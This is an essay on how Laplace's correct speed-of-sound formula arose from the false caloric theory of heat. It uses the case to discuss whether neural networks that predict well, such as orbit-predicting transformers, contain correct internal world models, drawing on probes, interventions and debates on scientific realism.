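# Right predictions from a wrong mechanism: Laplace's speed of sound and the internal models of AI systems

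## What is being asked, and what an internal model is

In 1816 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace corrected Isaac Newton's formula for the speed of sound in air. He reasoned from the caloric theory, in which heat is a weightless fluid. *History and outlook of statistical physics* describes the particles of this fluid as repelling one another and surrounding every particle of matter with an atmosphere that grows denser as the temperature rises. Physicists still use Laplace's formula, although no such fluid exists.

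A trained neural network can be right in a similar way. Developers train networks to predict the next word of a text, the weather or the shape of a protein, and many of these networks predict very well although nobody has checked how they arrive at their answers. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, observes that they often do so without the explicit theories that scientists have traditionally favoured. His main example is AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures. A network that predicts correctly may contain a correct internal model of the thing it predicts, or it may reach the right answers some other way, as Laplace reached his from an imaginary fluid.

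This matters in practice because developers judge neural networks mostly by their answers to test questions. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey methods for studying the insides of these networks. They write that whether good test results carry over to real use depends on the mechanism behind them, and that tests of the answers alone cannot identify that mechanism. A mechanism here is the set of parts that produce an outcome and the rules by which those parts act on one another.

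### How a network comes to predict

A neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each by an adjustable number called a weight, combines the results and passes on a new number. The numbers that units pass on while the network processes an input are called activations.

Suppose developers want a network to predict a planet's next position. They record the planet's position at regular intervals as pairs of coordinates, with the sun at the origin. The network receives the positions up to some moment and outputs a guess for the next one. A training program measures the error, for instance as the squared distance between the guess and the true position. For each of the network's adjustable numbers, called weights, it works out whether a small increase would raise or lower the error. It then shifts all the weights slightly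 in the direction that lowers the error and repeats this with more examples. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network with 109 million weights in much this way, on ten million simulated solar systems.

The procedure contains nothing about gravity. The developers choose the layout of the network, the data and the measure of error, and the procedure computes the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than a hundred experts, contrasts this with ordinary software, for which people write the instructions by hand. Barez and colleagues write that people specify "how models learn, but not what they learn".

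Training often happens in stages. Pre-training exposes the network to a very large and varied set of examples. Fine-tuning then trains the same network on a smaller dataset for a new task, such as reading radiological images.

To find out whether a network has done more than memorise, developers test it on examples kept back from training, called held-out test data. These usually come from the same source as the training data, so they share the training distribution, which is the range and mix of cases from which the training data came. If a network was trained on planets that circle one sun, the unfamiliar planets in such a test will also circle one sun. A high score is then good evidence about more planets of that sort, but it does not show what the network would output for a planet with two suns. The evidence is weaker still if test questions have leaked into the training data. Barez and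 colleagues report that even a single copy of a test there can inflate the score. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap" for the general problem that test results before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the world.

### Three claims about a network that predicts well

An evaluator who sees good test results might make any of three claims, which differ a good deal in strength. The *prediction claim* is that the network predicts well over some range of cases. The *tracking claim* is that something inside the network tracks the real state of the world. The *mechanism claim* is that the network computes its answers from that state by the right rules.

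"State" here means the information that, given the rules, determines what happens next. For a planet, Vafa and colleagues take it to consist of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies involved.

An internal model, or world model, is a structure inside a trained system that represents the state of something outside it and that the system uses to compute its output. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) illustrates the idea with a robot vacuum cleaner whose network takes in camera images of a living room and outputs motor commands. If the network computes the robot's position on a simplified floor plan as an intermediate step, and that position is enough to determine the commands, then the floor plan is its internal model of the room. So a network has an internal model when the tracking claim holds and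 the network uses the tracked state in producing its answer. The mechanism claim concerns whether that model is the right one.

In 1943 Kenneth Craik proposed that the mind carries small-scale models of reality and uses them to anticipate events. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), from a team at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, finds no consensus on what a world model is. Some researchers mean an internal representation that captures the entities and causes in a situation. Others mean any system that can generate plausible futures for a situation. Under the second meaning, a good enough predictor has a world model by definition, so whether it has one is an open question only under the first.

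### One planet, three ways to predict it

A planet moves in a circular orbit of radius 1 around a sun at (0, 0), advancing 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) between observations. Its last two positions were (0.980, −0.199) and (1, 0). Where will it be next?

A lookup table that stores the whole orbit can return (0.980, 0.199). The prediction claim holds for every orbit in the table, yet the table contains no velocity, mass or distance from the sun. Li and colleagues describe a similar program, which correctly predicts every board position in tic-tac-toe from a stored list of move sequences, and they see no use in saying that it has a model of the game. They also require a simple relation, such as a linear one, between an internal state and what it stands for. Row numbers assigned at random don't meet this requirement, even though each row corresponds to one place on the orbit.

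A curve-fitter uses the past positions to work out the planet's elliptical orbit (here a circle) and speed, then continues the curve by one step. It also predicts (0.980, 0.199). Johannes Kepler described orbits geometrically in the seventeenth century, with great precision, but could not explain why planets follow such paths. The curve-fitter tracks real facts about the planet, the size and shape of its orbit and its place on it, so the tracking claim holds for those facts. The mechanism claim fails because the sun's pull bends the planet's path from moment to moment, and nothing in the solar system fits an ellipse to the planet's past positions.

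Newton's rule uses that pull. It extends the line through the last two positions by one more step and then corrects for the planet's fall towards the sun:

next ≈ 2 × current − previous − (Δt)² × GM × current / distance³

Here Δt is the time between observations, G is the gravitational constant, M is the mass of the sun, and "distance" is how far the planet is from the sun. In the example's units, GM is 1 and Δt is 0.2, so the rule gives 2 × (1, 0) − (0.980, −0.199) − 0.04 × (1, 0), which is again (0.980, 0.199).

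All three methods agree to three decimal places, so comparing the answer with the planet's observed position will not show which method produced it. Their answers would differ after a collision at (1, 0) that changed the planet's speed. The table would keep returning positions on the old circle. A curve-fitter with a hundred old positions in its record would stay wrong for many steps. Newton's rule would give one wrong answer and recover as soon as it had a single position from after the collision.

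### Underdetermination

When different mechanisms fit the same evidence equally well, philosophers call the problem underdetermination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* introduces it with the example of a shopper who spent $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. We can tell from the total that the shopper didn't buy six oranges, but not whether they bought one orange and eight apples or two oranges and six apples.

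Underdetermination can be transient, when the evidence so far is too thin, or permanent, when no possible evidence would decide. Ordinary orbits don't settle the choice between the curve-fitter and Newton's rule, but this underdetermination is transient because a collision does. Two networks that gave the same output for every possible input would be harder to tell apart, because no test of their answers could separate them. Yet, as Barez and colleagues point out, one might rely on robust features of the problem and the other on brittle shortcuts. Researchers can still look for that difference inside the networks.

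The encyclopedia describes a second difficulty, which it traces to the French physicist Pierre Duhem. A prediction follows only from a whole group of assumptions, so when it fails, we can't tell from the failure alone which assumption is wrong. When Uranus strayed from its calculated orbit, astronomers kept Newton's mechanics and gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets, which led them to Neptune in 1846. The same strategy failed for Mercury, because the planet they postulated did not exist and the error was in Newton's theory. Similarly, when a network misplaces a planet, we can't tell from the error alone whether it tracked the state badly or applied a wrong rule to a state it tracked well.

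### Looking inside: probes and interventions

Real networks can differ in the way the planet example suggests. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trained transformers, the type of network behind most current language systems, on simulated orbits. They varied how many past positions each network could use, then examined the activations with linear probes.

A linear probe is a simple classifier or regression that estimates a quantity from a network's internal activations. The researcher runs the network on many examples, records the activations and the quantity's true value for each, and finds the weighted sum of activations that best matches the true values. R² measures the fit, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. In the network restricted to two past positions, Liu and colleagues could read off the gravitational force almost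 perfectly (R² of about 0.999) and the dimensions of the ellipse less well (about 0.9). With a hundred past positions, the pattern reversed, to about 0.998 for the ellipse and 0.9 for the force. They call the short-memory network Newtonian and the long-memory network Keplerian. The Keplerian network predicted better over long stretches because noise disturbed it less, so its better forecasts did not indicate a mechanism closer to the physics.

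The length of the memory changed the networks' inductive bias, which is the kind of rule a learning system tends to favor when several fit the data. Fine-tuning is another way to examine that bias. Vafa and colleagues took their own orbit network, which was almost perfect on held-out solar systems, and fine-tuned it to output forces, but the law of gravity implied by its answers was nonsense.

A good probe score supports the tracking claim, but not conclusively. A planet's velocity is roughly the difference between its last two positions divided by the time between them. This is a linear function of the input, so a probe could find velocity even in a network that only passed its input along. For this reason, Li and colleagues do not count a model as learned if a function as simple as the probe could read it straight from the data. A probe also does not show whether the network uses the information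 it finds. The labels "Newtonian" and "Keplerian" are therefore inferred from which quantities are easiest to read.

Testing the mechanism claim requires an intervention, which means deliberately changing one part of a system to see what else changes. A researcher can overwrite some activations partway through a computation and let the rest of the computation run. Suppose some activations seem to encode the planet's distance from the sun. If the network uses them as Newton's law requires, replacing them with the values for twice the distance should reduce the computed force to a quarter and shift the predicted position accordingly. If the prediction doesn't change, the distance could be read from those activations, but the network didn't use them to make the prediction.

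### What "the right mechanism" can mean

A network has no planets in it, so having the right mechanism cannot mean being made of the same stuff as the solar system. It can mean having the same causal relations among the same variables, at some level of description. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, make this precise. They describe a system as a causal model, that is, a list of variables with a rule for each that computes its value from the others. To intervene is, in the simplest case, to replace one of the rules with a fixed value. A detailed model, say of every activation in a network, then implements a simpler one, say of distance, force and next position, if a translation between the two holds up under interventions:

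translation of (detailed model after a change) = simple model after the translated change

Altering the network and then translating the outcome has to give the same result as translating the alteration and then running the simple model with it.

Their example is a small circuit with four inputs, each 0 or 1. It checks whether the first two inputs match, whether the last two match, and whether those two checks agree. They also give a network of thirteen variables that produces the same answers by multiplying matrices and setting negative numbers to zero. In this network, the check on the first two inputs corresponds to whether two particular units hold equal values, not to any single unit. If one overwrites that pair with the values it would take on a different input, the output changes exactly as the circuit's output does when the result of that check is replaced in the same way.

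The phrase "at some level of description" matters here. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) notes that in an obvious sense researchers already know all the low-level causal facts about a network, since they can read every weight. They want a simpler account that stays faithful to those facts. Whether a mechanism counts as correct also depends on the level. Newton's law is slightly wrong about Mercury, so a network that computed Newtonian forces would have the right mechanism only at a level that ignores such small discrepancies.

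The choice of mapping between a physical system and a computation causes more trouble. Philosophers have long worried that if any mapping is allowed, too many systems will count as carrying out too many computations. Geiger and colleagues accept that looser rules for mapping allow too many claims about what a system represents, and researchers still debate which restrictions to impose. An evaluator who makes the mechanism claim therefore has to say which variables they mean, how those variables map onto the network, and under which interventions the mapping has held.

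## How Laplace got the speed of sound right with a false theory of heat

### Newton's formula

Sound travels through air as a train of compressions. A vibrating string squeezes the air beside it, that air pushes on the air further along, and so on. The stiffer the air, the faster a compression moves, and the denser the air, the slower. Newton, in *Philosophiae Naturalis Principia Mathematica* (first edition 1687), gave the rule:

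speed of sound = √(pressure / density)

Newton stated his result on the condition that the pressure of air rises in proportion to its density. This is Boyle's law, which says that air squeezed into half its volume has twice the pressure. The law holds only if the air stays at the same temperature, and Newton did not know that the compressions in a sound wave warm the air.

To calculate the speed of sound, Newton imagined an atmosphere with the same density at every height. He took mercury to be 11,890 times as dense as air, so a column of air 29,725 feet high would balance the 30 inches of mercury in a barometer. He then deduced that sound would travel 186,768 feet, the circumference of a circle with that radius, in the time a pendulum of that length takes to swing out and back. That time is 190¾ seconds, which gives a speed of 979 feet per second.

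Experiments gave a higher figure. *Sound*, an article in the 1842 *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, lists 1,142 feet per second for the English measurements by Flamsteed and Halley and by Derham. Newton reached this figure with two adjustments, explained in a note to *Proposition 50*. He supposed that air consists of solid particles about as dense as water or salt, that sound crosses these particles instantly, and that the gaps between them are eight or nine times as wide as the particles. This let him add a ninth of 979, or 109 feet, which brought the speed to 1,088. He also supposed that one part in eleven of the atmosphere is vapour that stays still while sound passes. With less matter to move, sound would travel faster by a factor of √(11/10), or roughly 21/20, which brought the speed to 1,142.

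Newton had measured neither the particles nor the vapour, and he knew what total he needed. Acoustics Today (2009) calls his correction for the size of the particles "imaginative and specious". Both corrections were wrong, since sound does not pass instantly through particles of air, and vapour does move with the sound wave. His adjusted speed nevertheless matched the experiments to the foot, which is closer than Laplace ever came.

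According to Whewell's *History of Acoustics*, Lagrange and Euler rebuilt the theory of sound from 1759 onwards but arrived at the same formula, which still gave a speed too low by "about one-sixth of the whole". Lagrange noticed that the predicted speed would be correct if pressure rose somewhat faster than density, as density to the power 1 + k, with a suitable k. But Truesdell writes in *The Tragicomical History of Thermodynamics* (1980) that Lagrange had no physical reason for such a k, and calls the observation an "old comment" that left k to be chosen to fit.

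### Laplace's explanation

Laplace suspected that Newton's calculation had left out the effect of heat. At his urging, the physicist Jean-Baptiste Biot worked on the idea in 1802. In Truesdell's reconstruction, Biot argued that compressing air warms it, and that for small compressions the warming is proportional to the compression. The speed of sound should therefore be Newton's value multiplied by √(1 + k), where k depends on how much the air warms. Siméon Denis Poisson made much the same argument in 1808. Since no one had measured the warming, he worked backwards from the observed speed of sound and got k = 0.4254 at 6 °C. At that value, air would warm by one degree when it lost a 116th of its volume.

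In December 1816 Laplace gave k a meaning in a short paper read to the French Academy of Sciences, *On the Speed of Sound in Air and Water*. He reasoned from caloric, the fluid that many physicists took heat to be. Caloric was supposed to be indestructible, so if air grew warmer without taking any in, the extra warmth had to come from caloric already there. Laplace held that when air expands on heating, only part of the caloric it takes in raises its temperature. The rest becomes latent, present in the air but without effect on a thermometer. If the air is then squeezed back to its old volume, the latent caloric comes out and warms it.

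He applied this to a sound wave. Heat spreads through air far more slowly than the air vibrates, so practically no caloric escapes from between two neighbouring molecules during a single vibration. As the molecules approach each other, their repulsion grows both because they are closer and because the latent caloric comes out and raises their temperature. Newton had counted only the effect of distance. The added repulsion from the heating makes the air stiffer, so sound travels faster.

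Physicists now call a change adiabatic if no heat enters or leaves while it happens. Laplace's result for adiabatic vibrations was

speed of sound = √(γ × pressure / density)

where γ, the heat-capacity ratio, is the specific heat of air at constant pressure divided by its specific heat at constant volume. A specific heat is the amount of heat that warms a given mass by one degree. Air that is free to expand needs more heat per degree than air in a closed vessel, so γ is greater than 1. In Laplace's terms, the difference is the caloric that becomes latent. Biot's and Poisson's k is simply γ − 1.

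### What number to put under the square root

Laplace tested his formula at 6 °C. Newton's formula gives 282.42 metres per second at that temperature, and members of the Academy had measured 337.18 in 1738. Newton's figure is therefore about a sixth too low. (The English translation of Laplace's paper makes it "a little less than one sixth" of the measured speed, which the numbers rule out.)

For γ, Laplace turned to experiments that François Delaroche and Jacques-Étienne Bérard had published a few years earlier. They had cooled two equal volumes of air by about 80 degrees, one at atmospheric pressure and the other at 1.36 times that pressure. The compressed air gave off 1.24 times as much heat. Laplace assumed, as many physicists did, that the heat in air at constant pressure is proportional to its volume. On that assumption γ equals the fractional difference in pressure divided by the fractional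 difference in heat, so

γ = 0.36 / 0.24 = 1.5

Multiplying 282.42 by √1.5 gives 345.89 metres per second, though the paper prints 345.45. Both figures are between 2 and 3% above the measured speed. Laplace thought experimental error might account for the difference, and he took the close agreement as indisputable proof that latent heat explained why Newton's value was too low.

His confidence was misplaced, because the value of 1.5 came from two mistakes. The first was in the measurements. At 1.36 times the pressure, the same volume holds 1.36 times as much air. If each gram gives off the same heat at both pressures, as it very nearly does, Delaroche and Bérard should have found a ratio of 1.36, not 1.24. Laplace's rule would then have given 0.36 / 0.36 = 1, which means no correction to Newton. The second mistake was the rule itself, which treats heat as a substance that a gas contains in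 a definite amount. The result was near the true value of about 1.4 only because the measurements were wrong.

Laplace also used the observed speed to calculate γ. If his formula is right, γ = (337.18 / 282.42)² = 1.4254, which is one more than Poisson's k from 1808. He suggested that this might be the most accurate way to find γ, since it was so hard to measure directly. The *Sound* article reports values that others measured. The table shows the speed at 6 °C for each value of γ.

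| Where γ comes from | γ | Speed at 6 °C (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Newton's formula, no warming | 1 | 282.4 |
| Clément and Desormes | 1.354 | 328.6 |
| Gay-Lussac and Welter | 1.3748 | 331.1 |
| Modern value | 1.4 | 334.2 |
| Worked back from the speed measured in 1738 | 1.4254 | 337.2 |
| Delaroche and Bérard, by Laplace's rule | 1.5 | 345.9 |

The values from Clément and Desormes and from Gay-Lussac and Welter are the real support for the formula because they were not derived from sound. Either value removes most of Newton's error, leaving the speed 2 or 3% too low. The value calculated from the speed of sound is bound to reproduce that speed. The *Britannica* article makes this complaint about the French physicist Pierre Louis Dulong, who settled on 1.421 by averaging other people's measurements of the speed of sound. It remarks that such a number "answers admirably" because the reasoning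 is circular.

### The cannons of 1822

Laplace wanted a better measurement of the speed of sound because wind might have distorted the 1738 measurement. At his request the Bureau des Longitudes, the French office for astronomy and navigation, set up cannons on two hills south of Paris, at Villejuif and Montlhéry. *Exercice II. La nuit du 21 juin 1822* (2010), a French school examination based on the original report, describes the procedure. Starting at eleven at night on 21 and 22 June 1822, crews fired from both hills so that the wind's effect would cancel out. Observers timed the interval between the flash and the bang. The hills were 18,612 metres apart, the sound took 54.6 seconds on average, and the air was at 15.9 °C.

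Later accounts disagree about which speed was predicted and which was measured. IMCCE's *La Connaissance des temps* (2022), a history of the journal that published the results, gives 340.889 metres per second as Laplace's value and 337.2 as the commission's. But the higher figure is the measured one, because 18,612 metres in 54.6 seconds is 340.9 metres per second, which the solution to the same examination also gives. The lower figure may be the same measurement adjusted to 10 °C, which gives about 337.3. It is also very close to what Laplace's formula gives for the night of the experiment, when the temperature was 15.9 °C. Newton's formula gives about 287.5 at that temperature, and correcting it with Gay-Lussac and Welter's γ gives 337.1.

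So at equal temperature the prediction was almost 4 metres per second below the measurement, a gap of about 1%. In *Vitesse du son*, François Arago, one of the observers, wrote that he thought the average time was accurate to one or two tenths of a second. An error of that size would change the speed by about 1 metre per second at most, so timing does not explain the gap. Most of the gap came from the value used for γ. With the modern value of 1.4, the formula gives 340.2 metres per second, which is within Arago's margin.

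### Why a false theory gave the right formula

Laplace's 1816 paper states the formula without deriving it. He and Poisson supplied derivations over the following years, and Mendoza's *A Sketch for a History of Early Thermodynamics* (1961) sets out the reasoning in modern notation. Poisson assumed that the heat in a gas, q, depends only on its pressure and density, so the gas would contain the same amount of heat however it reached its present state, as one would expect if heat were an indestructible fluid.

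The pressure p, volume V and temperature T of a fixed mass of gas are related by pV = RT, where T is measured from absolute zero and R is a constant for that mass. The heat needed to warm this mass by one degree is Cv at constant volume and Cp at constant pressure.

If the volume stays fixed and the pressure rises by a small amount dp, the temperature rises by V dp / R, which takes heat Cv V dp / R. If the pressure stays fixed and the volume grows by dV, the temperature rises by p dV / R, which takes heat Cp p dV / R. Any small change is a combination of these:

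dq = (Cv V dp + Cp p dV) / R

In an adiabatic change no heat enters or leaves, so dq = 0. Dividing through by Cv and pV leaves

dp / p = −γ dV / V

If γ is constant, adding up many such small changes gives

pV^γ = constant

Halving the volume of air at constant temperature doubles its pressure. If the compression is adiabatic, meaning that no heat enters or leaves the air, the pressure instead rises by a factor of 2^1.4, or 2.64, and the air warms from 15 °C to about 107 °C.

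The speed of sound is the square root of the ratio of elasticity to density. Elasticity is the rise in pressure divided by the fractional loss of volume that causes it. For a gas, it equals p at constant temperature and, by the equation above, γp in an adiabatic change. Replacing p with γp turns Newton's formula into Laplace's.

Laplace and Poisson thus had a theory of heat that connected the speed of sound to measurements of specific heat, two things that had seemed unrelated. Their contemporaries took this as proof of Poisson's assumption about q, that a gas contains a definite amount of heat. Mendoza points out that it was not proof, because the ratio of the adiabatic to the constant-temperature elasticity equals the ratio of the specific heats on any theory of heat. The equality follows from the definitions of those quantities. The derivation added the heat needed for two kinds of small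 change and set the sum to zero, without using Poisson's assumption.

We can check this with the modern theory, in which heat is a form of energy, not a substance that the gas stores. Compressing a gas does work on it, and if no heat escapes, all of that work warms the gas, so Cv dT = −p dV. Substituting dT = (p dV + V dp) / R, and using the modern result that Cp − Cv = R, gives Cv V dp = −Cp p dV. This is the same equation as before, so the two theories give the same change in pressure even though they differ on where the warmth comes from.

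Truesdell reaches the same conclusion by a more general route. He finds that Laplace took the decisive step when he stated that sound vibrations are adiabatic, and that the rest follows from the rules for measuring heat, whatever heat is. In the 1820s Laplace added an elaborate model of the forces between molecules and caloric. Whewell, in *History of Thermotics*, observed that this model rests entirely on heat being a material substance. But Truesdell shows that the model's quantities cancel out of every formula about heat that Laplace drew from it. Poisson had already seen in 1823 that the formula did not need the model, although he kept the assumption about q.

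Laplace's mechanism was therefore partly right. Air in a sound wave does warm when compressed, the heat does not have time to escape, and the warming stiffens the air. He had the correct causes in terms of pressure, volume and temperature, but he explained them with a fluid that does not exist. Philosophers still dispute whether the idea of this fluid contributed to his success.

Mendoza quotes a memoir from the 1780s in which Laplace and the chemist Antoine Lavoisier declined to choose between heat as a fluid, called caloric, and heat as the motion of particles. They thought one could turn statements about motion into statements about caloric by exchanging a few words, which was nearly true for the speed of sound.

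### The prediction that belonged to caloric

The two theories make different predictions when a gas goes through a cycle of changes and returns to its starting state. If the heat in a gas depends only on its present state, the gas must give off exactly as much heat over the cycle as it takes in.

Suppose someone raises the pressure of a gas by Δp at fixed volume, lets it expand by ΔV at fixed pressure, lowers the pressure again and finally squeezes the gas back to its old volume. If both specific heats are constant, the heat taken in exceeds the heat given off by

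(Cp − Cv) × Δp × ΔV / R

In the modern theory, this is the work the gas has done on its surroundings, but in caloric theory it has to be zero. If the specific heats were constant, Cp would then equal Cv, γ would be 1, and sound would travel at Newton's speed. So anyone who accepted both caloric theory and Laplace's correction had to hold that the specific heats of air vary. Truesdell drew this conclusion in 1973 and could find no one who had published it before him.

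Laplace did hold that they vary, and he had a formula for it. Since q does not change in an adiabatic process, and neither does pV^γ, q must depend on pV^γ alone, or equally on its root p^(1/γ) V. Laplace chose the simplest possibility, a constant plus a multiple of that root. Replacing V by RT / p gives

q = A + B × T × p^((1−γ)/γ)

where A and B are constants. The specific heat at constant pressure is the amount by which q grows per degree, so it is proportional to p^((1−γ)/γ). With γ = 1.4 the exponent is about −0.29, and the specific heat of air should fall as its pressure rises.

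This explained quantitatively why compression warms a gas. In the caloric theory, compressed air has less room for caloric at a given temperature, so it must give some up, "like water from a sponge" in Mendoza's phrase.

Delaroche and Bérard seemed to have observed the effect. Besides their work at ordinary pressure, they made two measurements on air at 1,006 millimetres of mercury, where normal atmospheric pressure is 760. Laplace's formula predicts

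(1006 / 760)^(−0.286) = 0.923

or a fall of 7.7%. Mendoza reports that they found a fall of about 10% and calls the agreement almost exact, which is generous for these figures. The numbers that Laplace quoted from the same work agree better. Air at 1.36 times the pressure gave off 1.24 times the heat, so the heat per gram fell by 8.8%. For that rise in pressure the formula gives 8.0% if one uses Gay-Lussac and Welter's γ, which owed nothing to Delaroche and Bérard. Using γ = 1.5 would prove little, since Laplace had extracted that value from the very measurements in question.

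The effect does not exist. At these pressures the specific heat of air is practically constant, and Delaroche and Bérard had made an experimental error of a little under 10%. Mendoza (1990), in *Delaroche and Bérard and experimental error*, describes how influential the error was. Their work had won a prize from the Institut de France, most of their other results were good, and physicists regarded their specific heats as the best available. In 1862, the French chemist Victor Regnault finally showed conclusively that the effect was spurious.

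Meanwhile, other work appeared to support it. In 1824 the engineer Sadi Carnot, who also reasoned from caloric, derived a somewhat different law, in which the specific heat falls with the logarithm of the pressure. In 1837 the physicist von Suerman measured the specific heat of air at reduced pressures and found that Carnot's law fitted better than Laplace's. Physicists could then argue about which caloric formula was right while agreeing that the specific heat varied with pressure.

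There were reasons to doubt Laplace's formula. At a hundredth of atmospheric pressure, it makes the specific heat of air 3.7 times its normal value, and the specific heat grows without limit as the air gets thinner. Truesdell suggests that Laplace may have felt no need to work out such cases, because all the experiments of the time covered a narrow range. John Herapath, an early supporter of the idea that heat is molecular motion, questioned Delaroche and Bérard's measurements, but his contemporaries dismissed him as a crank.

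The evidence for caloric was weaker than it looked in two ways. Laplace's prediction of the speed of sound was correct, but it would have been just as correct without caloric. The predicted fall in specific heat did depend on caloric, but it agreed with experiment only because the experiment was faulty.

### What replaced caloric

The best-known objection to caloric came in 1798, when Count Rumford reported that boring a cannon produces heat for as long as the boring continues, which is hard to explain if the heat is a fluid stored in the metal. According to Mendoza, this did not trouble the French, who replied that a body contains an enormous amount of caloric and that friction rubs off only a negligible part of it, much as rubbing produces static electricity. Poisson defined q as the heat above an arbitrary starting point, so his equations did not include the total.

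James Prescott Joule's experiments of the 1840s were much harder to reconcile with the fluid theory of heat. In one, he turned a small dynamo inside a vessel of water while a battery sent current through the dynamo. The water received more or less heat than the current alone would have produced, depending on which way he turned the dynamo, and the difference was proportional to the work he did. He then produced heat by forcing water through narrow holes, by rubbing solids together and by compressing air. The work needed to produce a given amount of heat agreed to within 15% across the experiments, at a little over 4 joules per calorie. If heat were a fluid hidden in the materials, there would be no reason to expect such different processes to produce the same amount of heat per unit of work.

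In another experiment, Joule let compressed air escape from one cylinder into another without pushing against anything outside. One cylinder cooled and the other warmed by the same amount, so there was no net change in heat. According to caloric theory, the expansion itself should have made caloric latent. On that theory, if the air doubled its volume without drawing heat from its surroundings, pV^γ would stay the same, and air that began at 15 °C would end about 70 degrees colder. In the modern theory, air cools when it expands in a sound wave because it does work on the air around it, so air that expands without doing work should not cool overall. Because the change in volume is the same whether or not the air does work, the experiment could distinguish the two explanations, which the speed of sound could not.

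William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, admired Joule's work but still wrote in 1849 as if heat were conserved, partly because he knew of no case in which heat turned back into work. In 1850 Rudolf Clausius reconciled Joule's work with Carnot's theory of engines by giving up only what he called "the subsidiary statement that no heat is lost". Thomson followed in 1851. Saslow (2020), in *A History of Thermodynamics*, explains that Laplace's function q was wrong because the heat a gas takes in between two states depends on the route, so a state has no fixed amount of heat.

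Much of the mathematics survived. Clausius introduced the internal energy of a gas, which does depend only on its state, and handled it with the methods that Laplace and Poisson had used for q. In 1865 he named a second such quantity, entropy. Mendoza says that caloric theory had one heat function where modern thermodynamics has two. In a sound wave, the energy of each bit of air rises and falls as the surrounding air does work on it, while its entropy stays almost constant. Laplace correctly assumed that some quantity stays constant during a vibration, but he misidentified it. Physicists had abandoned caloric about a decade before Regnault discredited the measurements that had supported it.

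### Where the adiabatic formula fails

Laplace's formula holds for ordinary sounds in open air. In water, the correction for heat makes almost no difference, because water expands so little when warmed that its γ is very close to 1. Jean-Daniel Colladon and Charles Sturm measured the speed of sound in Lake Geneva in the 1820s and concluded that Newton's formula was correct for water (Wirgin, 2017, *On the velocity of sound in water*).

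The assumption that no heat escapes can also fail in a narrow tube, where much of the air is close to a wall. The wall takes up heat from the compressed air and returns it to the expanded air, which brings the vibrations closer to Newton's case of constant temperature. Friction against the wall slows the sound further. Dulong tried to find the speed of sound from the notes of pipes, and the *Sound* article reports that his results were repeatedly lower than the speed in open air. Such wall effects probably account for part of the shortfall.

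Laplace neglected the flow of heat because, he reasoned, a vibration is over too quickly for it to matter. In open air, however, heat flow matters more in fast vibrations than in slow ones. In a note of 1,000 vibrations per second, the warm and cool regions are about 17 centimetres apart, and heat would need minutes to even out their temperatures. Doubling the frequency halves the time available, but it also halves the distance, which cuts the time heat needs to a quarter. Heat has enough time to flow between the regions only at around a billion vibrations per second. By then the wavelength is not much longer than the distance a molecule travels between collisions, and air no longer behaves as a continuous fluid. In very thin air, where molecules travel further between collisions, this happens at lower frequencies.

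Like Newton's derivation, the formula also assumes that the changes in pressure are small compared with the pressure of the air. A strong compression heats the air, and sound moves faster through hotter air. If the density rises by 10%, the local speed of sound rises by about 2%, so the dense parts of a very loud wave catch up with the parts ahead of them. This can form a shock wave, like the one from an explosion, which travels faster than Laplace's formula predicts.

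## When success counts as evidence that a theory is true

Laplace thought that the agreement between his formula and the measured speed of sound proved his explanation. Philosophers have turned this kind of reasoning into the main argument for scientific realism, the view that successful scientific theories are probably at least approximately true. They call it the no-miracles argument, after Hilary Putnam's remark in the 1970s that without realism the success of science would be a miracle. Fahrbach gives the example of germs in *Scientific Revolutions and the Explosion of Scientific Evidence*. If infectious diseases kept behaving as though microbes caused them, but actually had some other cause, the success of the germ theory would be an astonishing coincidence.

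*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes the argument's two conclusions, that the theory is approximately true and that the things it names exist. In the case of caloric, only the first holds, because Laplace was right about the warming although the fluid does not exist.

### Laudan's list

In 1981 the philosopher Larry Laudan replied to the realists with a list of false theories that had been successful for long periods. The list, reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science*, includes the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy, the humours of medicine, phlogiston, the ether and caloric. Laudan guessed that for every successful theory whose entities we still accept, there are half a dozen whose entities we now reject. Many philosophers have concluded that today's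 successful theories are probably false too, an inference called the pessimistic induction.

The six-to-one ratio is only a guess, and there is no agreed way to count theories. Moti Mizrahi instead took a random sample of 40 theories from a collection of 124 and found that scientists still accepted 72% of them, had abandoned 15% and were debating 12%. This does not settle much, because scientists can accept a false theory, as they did with caloric in 1816.

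Fahrbach points out that one or two counterexamples don't refute the no-miracles argument, which requires only that false theories rarely succeed. The argument would have a serious problem if a significant proportion of successful theories were false. He defends it on the grounds that today's best theories have passed far more and far better tests than any theory scientists later abandoned.

Most realists have responded by asking for novel predictions, meaning correct predictions of facts that were not built into the theory. Doctors could fit the theory of humours to almost any illness, so its success shows little. Requiring novel predictions removes most of Laudan's examples but not caloric. Vickers, in *A Confrontation of Convergent Realism*, lists twenty false theories or assumptions that led to successful predictions. Caloric comes first, and he gives the speed of sound as perhaps its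 best-known success.

### Whether the fluid did any work

In the 1990s Philip Kitcher and Stathis Psillos independently proposed that a successful prediction supports only a theory's working posits, meaning the assumptions needed to derive that prediction. The theory may also have idle posits, which play no part in the derivation. On this view a realist can admit that a successful theory contained falsehoods, provided that they were idle.

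Psillos used caloric as a test case. He argued that the theory's successful derivations did not depend on the assumption that heat is a material substance, because weaker assumptions were enough. Chang (2003), in *Preservative Realism and Its Discontents*, disagrees. He argues from the historical record that beliefs about caloric's properties, which later physicists rejected, were central to the theory's successes. He adds that even if part of a theory survives, its survival is not evidence that it is true.

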